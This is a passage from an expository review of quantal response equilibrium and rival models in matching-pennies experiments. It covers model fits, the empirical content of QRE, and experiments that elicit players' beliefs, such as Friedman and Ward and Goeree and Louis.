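| Logit equilibrium | 2.82 | 2.25 |
| Nash equilibrium | 3.41 | 2.99 |

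Impulse balance and the logit equilibrium do equally well on the first measure, which penalises large errors more heavily, but the logit equilibrium does better on the second. The sampling concepts did significantly better than impulse balance on the first measure, though they had predicted play only about as well as it did.

A good score doesn't show that people think the way a theory describes. The noise in action sampling comes from small samples and the noise in the logit equilibrium comes from errors or private shocks, while impulse balance involves no maximisation. Yet these models all predict similar frequencies. Selten and Chmura found it hard to explain why their three concepts agreed so closely, and called for experiments that would distinguish them.

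### Second-order expected utility

Beggs's own model explains the own-payoff effect without any errors. Its players are cautious about their opponent's choice but neutral towards their own randomizing, so mixing becomes a way to hedge. In the game from the first section, Row earns pX on average if Column plays Left and 1 − p if Column plays Right. Row chooses p to maximise

qU(pX) + (1 − q)U(1 − p), where U(x) = x^(1−ε)/(1 − ε).

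Playing Up for certain would leave Row with nothing against Right, so a cautious Row keeps some weight on Down even when Up pays more. Column solves a similar problem, and the two solutions together give

p/(1 − p) = X^(ε(1−ε)/(1+ε²)) and q/(1 − q) = X^(−(1−ε)/(1+ε²)).

At ε = 0 these are the Nash probabilities. When ε is between 0 and 1, a larger X raises p and lowers q. Both effects reverse when ε is above 1. With ε = 0.41, the formulas give p = 0.61 and q = 0.25 at X = 9. Multiplying all of a player's prizes by the same number doesn't change these probabilities, so the model predicts the same values for Games A, B and C. That agrees with the weak scale effects in those games.

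The log-likelihoods below are Beggs's, with the corrected logit figure for Game 4. Second-order expected utility and the plain logit equilibrium each have one parameter, and the last model has two.

| Data | Second-order expected utility | Logit | Logit with risk aversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 and 9 | −1239.3 | −1247.6 | −1238.6 |
| Games A to D | −5918.1 | −6287.6 | −5926.8 |
| Game 4 of 2003 | −457.0 | −471.3 | −455.2 |
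| Bonn games | −107,294 | −102,116 | −101,997 |

In the first three datasets, second-order expected utility fits better than the plain logit equilibrium and nearly as well as, or better than, the version with risk aversion, which has one more parameter. In the Bonn games it fits much worse than both.

The reason is that Nash play in Games 1 to 6 leaves players nothing to hedge. If Row plays Up with the Nash probability of 1/11 in Game 1, Row earns 100/11 points on average whatever Column does. The model therefore predicts Nash play in all six games, including a 91 per cent chance of Left in Game 1, but Column players chose Left only 69 per cent of the time. The logit equilibrium fits Column's play better because Column had little at stake. Given how often Row players chose Up, Left paid only 0.13 points more than Right, or about a fifth of a euro cent per round.

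The estimated ε is also higher in the Bonn games (0.69) than in the first three datasets (0.41 to 0.48). Within the Bonn games, Beggs rejects the hypothesis of a constant parameter for each of the three models.

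## Tests that do not assume the logit formula

When a logit model does not fit the data, either the logit formula is wrong or the players are not in a quantal response equilibrium (QRE). Telling which is the case requires a test of QRE that assumes less about how players respond to payoffs, but not so little that no data could reject QRE.

### Shocks that can explain anything

Haile, Hortacsu and Kosenok (2008), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, proved that if the payoff shocks may have any distribution, QRE can reproduce any choice probabilities strictly between 0 and 1 in any finite game. This remains true if a player's shocks must be independent of each other or must all have the same distribution, but imposing both requirements rules out some choice probabilities.

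Goeree and colleagues (2005) illustrate the problem with one option that pays 1 and another that pays 2. In the example with independent shocks, described earlier, the worse option's shock is +2 nine times in ten and −18 otherwise. In a second example, the shocks have the same distribution but are not independent. The better option's shock is drawn uniformly from −10 to 10, and the worse option's shock is 2 higher, or 18 lower if adding 2 would take it above 10. Both shocks are then uniform on that range, yet the player takes the worse option 90 per cent of the time.

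The same construction works in a game. Suppose that in the game with X = 9, Row plays Up only 10 per cent of the time while Column plays Left 90 per cent of the time. Up then pays Row an average of 8.1 and Down pays 0.1, so Row usually picks the much worse action. But suppose Down's payoff has a shock of +10 nine times in ten and −90 otherwise, and Right's has a shock of +9 one time in ten and −1 otherwise. Each player then always chooses the action with the higher payoff after the shock. Both shocks average zero, so these choice frequencies are a QRE.

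Haile and colleagues conclude that a good fit in a single game is not evidence for QRE unless the researcher restricted the shocks beforehand. They add that this is not a criticism of QRE itself, and that the usual logit model does make restrictive predictions.

### Restricting the responses

In every rigged case, the difference between the two shocks averages zero but is far more likely to favour one option than the other. If the difference were equally likely to be positive or negative, a player would choose the better of two actions more than half the time, whatever the shape of the distribution. Two normal shocks with different variances meet this condition, because their difference is symmetric around zero.

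With three options, unequal variances can cause trouble. Goeree and colleagues give an example in which the options pay 1, 2 and 3, and the normal shocks have variances of 10, 0.01 and 0.01. The player almost never takes the second option but often takes the first, which pays less. (They put the frequency of the first option near one half, but the normal distribution gives about 26 per cent.)

They propose two remedies. One is to require that the shocks be interchangeable, meaning that swapping the names of the actions leaves their joint distribution unchanged. The other is to ignore the shocks and restrict the responses directly, using the four axioms of regular QRE. In matching pennies, both remedies allow the same outcomes. Velez and Brown (2019), in *The paradox of monotone structural QRE*, show that the two can differ once some player has three or more actions, because interchangeable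 shocks then cannot generate every pattern in which players choose better actions more often.

### The outcomes that regular QRE allows

In the matching-pennies game of the 2005 paper, Row gets a prize Y at (Up, Left), 1 at (Down, Right) and −1 after a mismatch. Column gets 1 after a mismatch and −1 otherwise. The paper calls Row's prize X, but it is Y here because the first section uses X on a different scale. Adding 1 to every payoff and halving the result converts to that scale, so Y = 9 corresponds to X = 5.

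Up's expected payoff exceeds Down's by (Y + 3)q − 2, which is zero at q = 2/(Y + 3), or 1/6 when Y = 9. By the same argument as for the logit bounds, monotonicity then puts p above one half and q between 1/6 and 1/2. If all possible pairs (p, q) form a square with sides of length 1, this region is a rectangle with an area of 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6. For any Y of at least 1, the area is

1/2 × (1/2 − 2/(Y + 3)) = (Y − 1)/(4Y + 12).

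The area is zero at Y = 1, where the only regular QRE has both players choosing each action with probability 1/2, and it approaches 1/4 as Y grows. In the notation of the first section, the area is (X − 1)/(4X + 4), or 20 per cent of all outcomes at X = 9.

Regular QRE can therefore fail a test even if a researcher chooses new response curves for every game. At Y = 0, regular QRE allows only p below 1/2 and q between 1/2 and 2/3. This region touches the region for Y = 9 only at the point where both players choose each action with probability 1/2. If Row played Up 60 per cent of the time in both games, no regular QRE could explain it.

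Testing regular QRE does not require trying each of the infinitely many regular response curves. *S Equilibrium* (2023), which also covers games with more actions, cites a 2021 proof by Goeree and Louis that all the regular QRE of a game together form what they call its M-equilibrium choice set.

### What a good fit with two precisions means

As the proof section showed, a logit model with a separate λ for each player can reach every point in the rectangle. The 2005 paper shows that the same is true of any other shock distribution, as long as each player's two shocks are drawn independently from it and each player has a separate error rate.

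In Game A, for example, a logit model with λ = 0.42 per dime for Row and 4.0 for Column reproduces the observed frequencies exactly. A probit model does the same if the difference between a player's two shocks has a standard deviation of 38 cents for Row and 4 cents for Column. Data from one game cannot distinguish the two models, and a perfect fit by either shows only that the observed point is inside the rectangle. The logit formula makes a testable difference only when the researcher keeps λ the same across players or games.

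### The observed averages

The table compares the average frequencies from earlier sections with the region for each game, assuming that players care only about their expected money payoffs.

| Game | p = Pr(Up) and q = Pr(Left) allowed by regular QRE | Share of all outcomes | Observed p, q | Inside? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ochs, X = 4 | p above 0.5, q 0.2 to 0.5 | 15% | 0.542, 0.336 | Yes |
| Ochs, X = 9 | p above 0.5, q 0.1 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.595, 0.258 | Yes |
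| Game A | p above 0.5, q 0.1 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.643, 0.241 | Yes |
| Game B | p above 0.5, q 0.1 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.630, 0.244 | Yes |
| Game C | p above 0.5, q 0.1 to 0.5 | 20% | 0.594, 0.257 | Yes |
| Game D | p above 0.5, q 0.2 to 0.5 | 15% | 0.550, 0.328 | Yes |
| One-shot, 320 cents | p above 0.5, q 0.125 to 0.5 | 19% | 0.96, 0.16 | Yes |
| One-shot, 44 cents | p below 0.5, q 0.5 to 0.909 | 20% | 0.08, 0.80 | Yes |
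| Bonn Game 1 | p below 0.091 and q 0.5 to 0.909, or p 0.091 to 0.5 and q below 0.5 | 24% | 0.08, 0.69 | Yes |
| Bonn Game 7 | Same as Bonn Game 1 | 24% | 0.14, 0.56 | No |
| Game 4 of 2003 | p below 0.5 and q 0.469 to 0.5, or p 0.5 to 0.531 and q below 0.469 | 3% | 0.47, 0.65 | No |

Nine of the eleven averages are inside the regions QRE predicts. The support this gives QRE is limited because several rival models also predict points there. In the games with X above 1, impulse balance always predicts a point inside the rectangle, and so does Beggs's second-order expected utility when ε is between 0 and 1. The results are evidence against Nash equilibrium and against models in which Row ignores Row's own prize.

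The two failures are more informative. Game 4 was a demanding test because regular QRE with money payoffs allows only 3 per cent of outcomes there. Column's frequency of Left was 15 percentage points too high. In Bonn Game 7, Right paid Column about half a point more than Left on average, but Column players chose Left 56 per cent of the time. Kindness cannot explain this, because in that game Column helps Row by playing Right.

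### One response curve for both roles or several games

The test is stricter if it also assumes that both players share one response curve that depends only on the difference between expected payoffs. The player with more to gain must then choose the better action more often. At X = 9 with equal scales, this reduces the share of possible outcomes that the test allows from 20 to 12 per cent. Play in games A to D falls inside their rectangles but fails this stricter test, as the earlier comparison of the two roles showed.

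Haile and colleagues recommend comparing several games and assuming that the distribution of shocks is the same in all of them, which they call invariance. With two actions, a player must then choose an action more often when its payoff advantage grows. Row's choices in Games A to D do not follow this rule. Row chose Up less often in Game C (59 per cent) than in Game A (64 per cent), although Up's advantage was more than four times as large in Game C. The difference would be significant if all the choices were independent, but they were not. With risk aversion of r = 0.43, Up's advantage in utility is still about four times as large in Game C as in Game A.

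However, invariance may be the wrong assumption. Goeree and colleagues point out that a 25-cent error is unlikely in a decision about pennies but common in one about hundreds of dollars. For positive payoffs, they suggest a power rule in which the odds of one action over another are (π₁/π₂)^(1/µ), where µ has no units. Multiplying all of a player's prizes by the same factor leaves these odds unchanged, so the rule predicts identical play in Games A, B and C.

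At µ = 1, the odds are simply the ratio of the expected payoffs. Row chooses Up with odds of Xq to 1 − q, and Column chooses Right with odds of p to 1 − p. Column's rule gives q = 1 − p, and substituting this into Row's gives

p = √X/(1 + √X).

Impulse balance makes the same predictions. So a regular QRE with no fitted parameter and no risk aversion predicts too much Up but still fits Games A to D much better than the logit equilibrium with one fitted λ.

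Melo and colleagues applied the invariance idea to card games in which each player has three actions. With three actions, the condition becomes a set of inequalities that the choices must satisfy over every cycle of games. They had 96 students at the University of California, Irvine, play four games that differed only in Row's payoffs. The test statistic for the pooled data was 68.2, against a critical value of 30.0. The whole excess came from Row players, while Column players' choices satisfied every inequality. The result was the same when they replaced money with utility, with values of r from 0 to 0.99. As in Games A to D, the misfit came from the players whose own prizes changed.

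### Estimating the curve and the utility function together

The tests so far take the utility function as given. In the 2024 working paper published by the Bank of Canada, Hoelzemann and colleagues estimated utility and the distribution of errors at the same time. Their experiment at the University of Vienna in December 2022 used this game, with prizes in euros:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | m, 8 | 8, 16 |
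| **Down** | 8, n | 16, 8 |

The prizes m and n each took 20 values, from 10 to 48, which corresponds to an X between 0.25 and 5 for Row. Each of the 100 students kept the same role for 200 rounds and faced a new pair of prizes and a randomly chosen opponent in every round. Each student received the earnings from one randomly selected round.

Separating utility from errors is possible because n affects Row only through Column's behaviour. If the utility of 8 euros is set to zero, Up's advantage for Row is

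[u(m) + u(16)]q − u(16).

For a fixed m, this is a straight line in q. When n changes, Column plays Left more or less often, and Row's response to each q traces out part of Row's response curve. Another value of m gives a different line, but Row's choices must trace out the same curve if Row responds to Column's actual frequencies with a fixed utility function and a fixed distribution of errors.

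The design can also reveal a bias towards one action. At m = 16, Up's advantage at q = 0.6 equals Down's advantage at q = 0.4, whatever the utility function. So if errors are symmetric, an unbiased player's frequencies of Up in these two cases must add up to one. The Vienna students' bias towards the top action was equivalent to adding about 3 euros to that action's payoff.

Hoelzemann and colleagues compared four versions of the model, combining either risk-neutral or freely estimated utility with either logit or freely estimated errors. They tested whether the same utility and error functions explain choices in different parts of the range of prizes. They reject the model at the 5 per cent level if the test statistic is above 12.6.

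| Utility | Errors | Test statistic |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Logit | 245.7 |
| Free | Logit | 181.5 |
| Linear | Free | 94.7 |
| Free | Free | 93.8 |

All four versions fail, so the pooled data reject QRE itself and not only the logit formula. But with 20,000 choices, a test can detect even a small departure from a model. The versions with free errors achieved more than 90 per cent of the possible improvement over coin-flipping, and they also predicted best when the researchers fitted the model to half of the students and tested it on the others.

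Utility was close to linear for prizes up to about 40 euros, with significant risk aversion only above that. Compared with a logistic distribution of the same variance, the estimated errors were more often very small or very large and less often moderate. A mixture of careful and careless people would produce this pattern even if each person followed the logit formula with a different λ. That the formula does not fit the whole group is therefore weak evidence against it for individuals.

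Hoelzemann and colleagues also tested each student separately. They rejected the model with linear utility and logit errors for 70 per cent of students. The share fell to about 50 per cent when they relaxed one of these two assumptions and to 30 per cent when they relaxed both. These tests check whether a student responds to the opponents' actual frequencies, not whether play is in equilibrium, which depends on both sides.

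The fall from 70 to 30 per cent may partly reflect the flexible test's lower power. In simulations with 200 choices per role, the flexible test rejected QRE at the 5 per cent level in only 26 to 49 per cent of samples in which both players wrongly assumed that the other was tossing a coin. When the researchers gave the test the true utility and error functions, it rejected QRE in at least 82 per cent of those samples. Hoelzemann and colleagues also could not tell from choices alone why a student failed the test. They list concern for the other player's earnings, departures from expected utility and mistaken beliefs about the opponent as possible reasons.

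## Experiments that also ask players what they expect

Hoelzemann and colleagues could not separate mistaken beliefs from noisy choices. To do so, other experimenters have asked players how likely they think each of the opponent's actions is, and then compared those beliefs with what both sides did.

### Noise in choices or in beliefs

QRE assumes that players have correct beliefs about their opponents but choose noisily. In Friedman's alternative, noisy belief equilibrium, players' beliefs vary randomly and they best-respond to them. Two axioms tie these beliefs to the opponent's actual play. Unbiasedness requires a belief to be too high as often as it is too low. Belief-responsiveness requires the whole distribution of beliefs to shift towards an action when the opponent plays it more often.

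In the game from the first section, Row then plays Up whenever the belief about Left is above 1/(X + 1), and Column plays Left whenever the belief about Up is below one half. When X is above 1, q must be above 1/(X + 1). If it were not, at least half of Row's beliefs would be below the threshold, so p would be at most one half. Column would then play Left at least half the time, so q would be at least one half, which is more than 1/(X + 1). Since q is above 1/(X + 1), p is above one half, and q is therefore below one half.

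These are the bounds for regular QRE. Friedman proved that the two models allow the same outcomes in any one matching-pennies game. *Stochastic Choice and Noisy Beliefs in Games* (Friedman and Ward, 2025) extended this result to sets of games that differ only in X, with response rules held fixed across them. Researchers therefore cannot tell from choices in such games whether the noise was in players' choices or in their beliefs.

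The difference does matter for predictions elsewhere. Friedman and Ward invent an example with X = 4 and a smaller prize of 20, in which Row plays Up and Column plays Right, each 60 per cent of the time. Up then pays 32 on average and Down 12, while Right pays 12 and Left 8. Suppose the players could instead choose between these averages as sure payoffs. If the noise was in their beliefs, it disappears, and nearly everyone takes the larger amount. A QRE fitted to the original game still predicts that only 60 per cent will.

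A model with both kinds of noise is very permissive. At X = 4, it allows 51 per cent of all outcomes, while regular QRE allows 15 per cent. Testing it properly requires data on beliefs as well as choices.

### Six games without feedback

Friedman and Ward used the same payoff table with a smaller prize of 20 points. They set Row's other prize at 80, 40, 10, 5, 2 or 1 points, so X ranged from 4 down to 0.05. Each point gave a one per cent chance of winning $10. In the September 2024 version of the paper, they report on 164 undergraduates at Columbia and Barnard, 81 in Row's role and 83 in Column's.

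All 164 players first played 20 rounds, including each of the six games twice. In the second stage, 110 of them played 40 more rounds, including each game five times. In these rounds, they stated the probability that a randomly chosen opponent from the first stage had picked a given action, and then chose their own action against a recorded first-stage choice. The other 54 played the second stage without being asked for their beliefs. A person's five answers about a game all concerned the same first-stage choices, and nobody learned any results until the end.

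Players could win $5 prizes for their stated beliefs, through a variant of a mechanism by the economist Edi Karni. In its basic form, the player states the per cent chance that the opponent will choose a given action, and the computer draws a number r between 0 and 100. If the stated belief is above r, the player wins if the opponent chose that action. Otherwise the player wins with a chance of r per cent. Suppose someone believes 70 but states 50. If r is 60, they get a 60 per cent chance of winning instead of a bet they think has a 70 per cent chance. Stating the true belief therefore gives the player the best chance of winning, whatever their attitude to risk.

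The table compares first-stage choices with the median belief that the opposing players later stated about them.

| X | Nash Pr(Left) | Pr(Up) | Column's belief about Up | Pr(Left) | Row's belief about Left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.27 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0.51 | 0.33 | 0.66 | 0.65 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
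| 0.1 | 0.91 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

Row players' median beliefs were close to what Column players did. Column players were right that a larger X makes Up more common, but they exaggerated the effect by 18 to 30 percentage points in every game.

In the X = 2 game, for example, Row played Up 42 per cent of the time, so Left was the better choice for Column, and any regular QRE has Column playing Left more than half the time. Column players chose Left only 25 per cent of the time. Their median belief was that Row would play Up 69 per cent of the time, which made Right the sensible choice.

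Wrong beliefs can also make players look more precise than they are. In Game A, Column players had an implied λ of 4.0 per dime, about ten times that of Row players. If Column players believed that Row played Up 80 per cent of the time, instead of the actual 64, their implied λ would be about 1.9. This explanation can only be a guess, because nobody asked the players what they expected and they had 50 rounds to learn.

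### Which assumptions held

QRE has two kinds of assumption. Responsiveness and monotonicity describe how a player chooses given a belief, and the equilibrium condition requires that belief to be correct. Friedman and Ward tested the two kinds separately, mainly on Column players.

Choices were responsive to beliefs. When a Column player's belief in Up rose by one percentage point, the chance that the same person chose Left fell by 0.4 to 1 point. This happened even when beliefs were at least 30 points away from one half, where a small change cannot alter which action is better. A player who always best-responds would not react in that range, so this is evidence of noise in the choices themselves.

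Monotonicity held for Column players, who did not significantly favour the worse action at any level of belief. For Row players, whether it held depends on the assumed utility function. At X = 4, a risk-neutral Row player should favour Up once they believe Left is more than 20 per cent likely, but Row players favoured Up only when that belief passed about 35 per cent. Friedman and Ward counted this as a failure of monotonicity in their 2019 first draft. In the later version they attribute it to concave utility, and adding one curvature parameter removes nearly all the violations.

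With the utility function from Goeree, Holt and Palfrey's 2003 study, Row is indifferent when q = 1/(1 + X^(1−r)), so a threshold of 35 per cent at X = 4 corresponds to r = 0.55. That is not far from the study's estimate of 0.44, which assumed that beliefs were correct. Here the curvature appears when each player's stated belief replaces that assumption, so mistaken beliefs are unlikely to be its whole cause. Friedman and Ward do not call it risk aversion, because the prizes were chances of winning, as in Ochs's experiment, and risk aversion should not matter for those. Their fit to all six games, with a slightly different formula, gives a curvature of 0.87.

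Of the two axioms on beliefs, belief-responsiveness held with one exception: Row played Up slightly less often at X = 2 than at X = 0.5, but Column players expected the opposite. Unbiasedness failed for Column in every game, though Friedman and Ward could not reject it for Row. The data were therefore consistent with the assumptions about choices, after allowing for utility curvature, but not with the assumption of correct beliefs.

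Friedman and Ward explain the difference between the roles by salience. Row has one conspicuous prize, and both players think of it first. A Column player stops there and expects Row to chase it, while a Row player goes on to ask how Column will react. Row players took longer to answer in every game, which supports this explanation. The experiment also included two games in which one player has a dominant action, meaning one that is better whatever the opponent does, and everyone faced these games from both sides. People from both roles expected an opponent with a dominant action to take it about 85 per cent of the time. They differed on whether an opponent would respond when they themselves had the dominant action. Those who had been playing Row thought this 56 per cent likely, and those who had been playing Column thought it 33 per cent likely. Roles had been assigned at random, so the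 role itself must have produced the difference.

### How much each kind of noise explains

The same person often gave quite different answers about the same game. The gap between the highest and lowest of their five answers averaged 25 percentage points for Row players and 21 for Column players. Removing each person's trend over time reduced these averages only to 21 and 18.

To compare the two kinds of noise, Friedman and Ward predicted each person's choice frequency in each game in two ways. With noise only in choices, they replaced the person's five beliefs with their median and applied a noisy response rule fitted to that person. With noise only in beliefs, they assumed that the person best-responded to each of the five stated beliefs. These are the average distances between predicted and actual frequencies:

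| Prediction | Row players | Column players |
|---|---|---|
| Noise only in choices | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Noise only in beliefs | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| Coin-flipping | 0.36 | 0.41 |

Four Column players nearly always chose the worse action given their own beliefs, and may have been confused. Without them, noise in beliefs fits Column players slightly better than noise in choices, with an error of 0.09 rather than 0.10. Friedman and Ward conclude that the two kinds of noise are equally important.

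This is not a test of QRE, because the first prediction uses each person's own median belief, which for Column players was far from the truth. In the 2019 draft, Friedman and Ward instead gave everyone correct beliefs when they removed the noise from beliefs. Both predictions then missed the observed frequencies by a considerable margin. Noise in choices predicted Row's play better, and noise in beliefs predicted Column's play better. The later finding that the two kinds of noise are equally important therefore applies only to the scatter around each person's usual belief, not to the bias in that belief.

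### M equilibrium

Goeree and Louis propose M equilibrium, which keeps the noisy responses of QRE but requires much less of beliefs. Each player more often chooses the action that looks better given their belief. That belief can be wrong, but it must make the same action look better as the opponent's actual choices do. A Column player who expects Up 90 per cent of the time when the truth is 60 per cent meets this condition, because Right is better either way. M equilibrium predicts a set of choices and a set of beliefs, and it has no parameters to estimate.

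They tested it on five matching-pennies games. This is Game 1 of their study:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 20, 10 | 10, 60 |
| **Down** | 10, 20 | 20, 10 |

Up's expected payoff exceeds Down's by 20q − 10, and Right's exceeds Left's by 60p − 10, so the Nash equilibrium is p = 1/6 and q = 1/2. In this game, Column has the unequal prizes. The other four games add 40 to some or all of the payoffs, and each keeps the additions from the game before it. Game 2 adds 40 to Row's payoffs when Column plays Left, Game 3 to Column's payoffs when Row plays Up, Game 4 to Column's payoffs when Row plays Down, and Game 5 to Row's payoffs when Column plays Right. Game 5 is therefore Game 1 with 40 added to every payoff.

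As in the paired Bonn games, these constants leave the logit equilibrium unchanged at every λ. The five games also share one M equilibrium, a set in which p is between 1/6 and 1/2 and q is below 1/2. This set covers 17 per cent of all possible outcomes. The beliefs it allows, above 1/6 for Up and below 1/2 for Left, cover 42 per cent of all possible pairs of beliefs.

Sixteen people took part in each session. They played each game for eight rounds, never met the same opponent twice in a game, and saw the opponent's choice after every round. In each round they also marked their belief on a slider between the opponent's two actions. The computer then drew two random points, and the player won a prize if their mark was closer to the opponent's actual choice than at least one of them was. If the true belief is b and the player marks s, the chance of winning is

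b(1 − (1 − s)²) + (1 − b)(1 − s²).

Its derivative with respect to s is 2(b − s), so marking s = b is best.

Average choices and average beliefs both differed significantly from game to game, and beliefs differed from choices in all five games. Goeree and Louis conclude that the results contradict Nash equilibrium, logit QRE and its versions with differing λs, while average choices and beliefs both fall inside the M-equilibrium sets.

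The variation between games rules out a single λ. A researcher could fit a new λ to each game, but the incentives did not change, so there is no reason for λ to change. And no λ can reconcile the logit equilibrium with beliefs that differ from choices.

The first of these findings does not count against a logit equilibrium with risk aversion, though, because adding a constant to payoffs matters when utility is curved. With r = 0.44, Row is indifferent when Column plays Left 50 per cent of the time in Game 1 and 64 per cent of the time in Game 2. This could explain some of the variation between games, but not the gap between beliefs and choices, because the equilibrium requires correct beliefs whatever the utility function.

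M equilibrium is consistent with the variation but does not predict it, because it gives the same region for every game. It also fails in Friedman and Ward's game with X = 2, where Column's median belief made Right look better but Row's actual choices made Left better. Still, people are much better at guessing which action is better than at guessing the opponent's choice frequencies. On a broader set of thirteen games, *S Equilibrium* reports that 78 per cent of individual beliefs pointed to the same best action as the opponents' observed choices, even though the average belief was wrong in every game.

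### Do stated beliefs measure what players think?

If people act on the beliefs they state, their choices should usually be best responses to those beliefs. Wolff and Folli (2024) find that best-response rates in earlier studies vary widely and are too low to be explained by ordinary error rates of 5 to 10 per cent. In Friedman and Ward's games, Row players best-responded to their stated beliefs 64 per cent of the time and Column players 85 per cent. In Goeree and Louis's games, Row players did so 58 per cent of the time and Column players 72 per cent.

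Some of this unevenness comes from the games. Column players in Goeree and Louis's games should choose Right whenever they think the probability of Up is above 1/6, which is an easy decision. Row players had to judge whether the probability of Left was above or below one half, with only 10 points at stake on either side. A low rate can therefore result from a close decision as well as from a badly measured belief.

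A more serious problem is that asking players for their beliefs may change how they play. After Friedman and Ward started asking, the frequency of Up in the same group of Row players fell by 12 percentage points at X = 4 and rose by 13 at X = 0.5 and 19 at X = 0.25. In the second stage, Row players chose Up 38 per cent of the time when X was 4 and 65 per cent when it was 0.5, the reverse of the own-payoff effect. The group that was never asked for beliefs played the same way in both stages, so asking was the likely cause. Rutström and Wilcox had earlier found that asking for beliefs changed play in a similar game with feedback, also only for the player with unequal prizes.

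Friedman and Ward suggest that the question led Row players to think harder about Column. They therefore base their main tests on Column players, whose choices did not change significantly overall, though only narrowly (p = 0.066). Column players chose Left 9 to 11 points more often in three of the six games. Friedman and Ward also argue that the question could change which beliefs Row players hold without changing how they act on a given belief. But they accept that Row's stated beliefs may differ from those Row players had in the first stage, so the finding that Row was unbiased is less secure than the finding that Column was biased. Goeree and Louis asked for beliefs in every round, so the question may have affected play in their experiment too.

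People may also misreport their beliefs. But variation in a person's reports predicted what the person did next, which it would not have done if the underlying belief were fixed. The remaining alternative is that some people choose an action first and then state a belief that justifies it.

Misreporting could also make correct beliefs look biased, but only up to a point. Suppose true beliefs are unbiased, so that half are above the actual frequency of Up, and each report is equally likely to be above or below the true belief. All the reports from that half could exceed the actual frequency, but at most half the reports from the other half could. So no more than three-quarters of all reports should exceed it. At X = 4, many more than three-quarters of Column's reports did. The argument does not cover people who systematically exaggerate when they report.

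Finally, players in Friedman and Ward's experiment got no feedback on results, whereas researchers mostly apply QRE to people who have played many rounds. Friedman and Ward reply that first-stage choices were statistically indistinguishable from those in similar games with feedback, including Ochs's and McKelvey, Palfrey and Weber's. They expect experience to reduce both the bias and the noise, but slowly. To test this, they suggest giving different groups different numbers of rounds with feedback, then asking all of them for their beliefs in further rounds without feedback.
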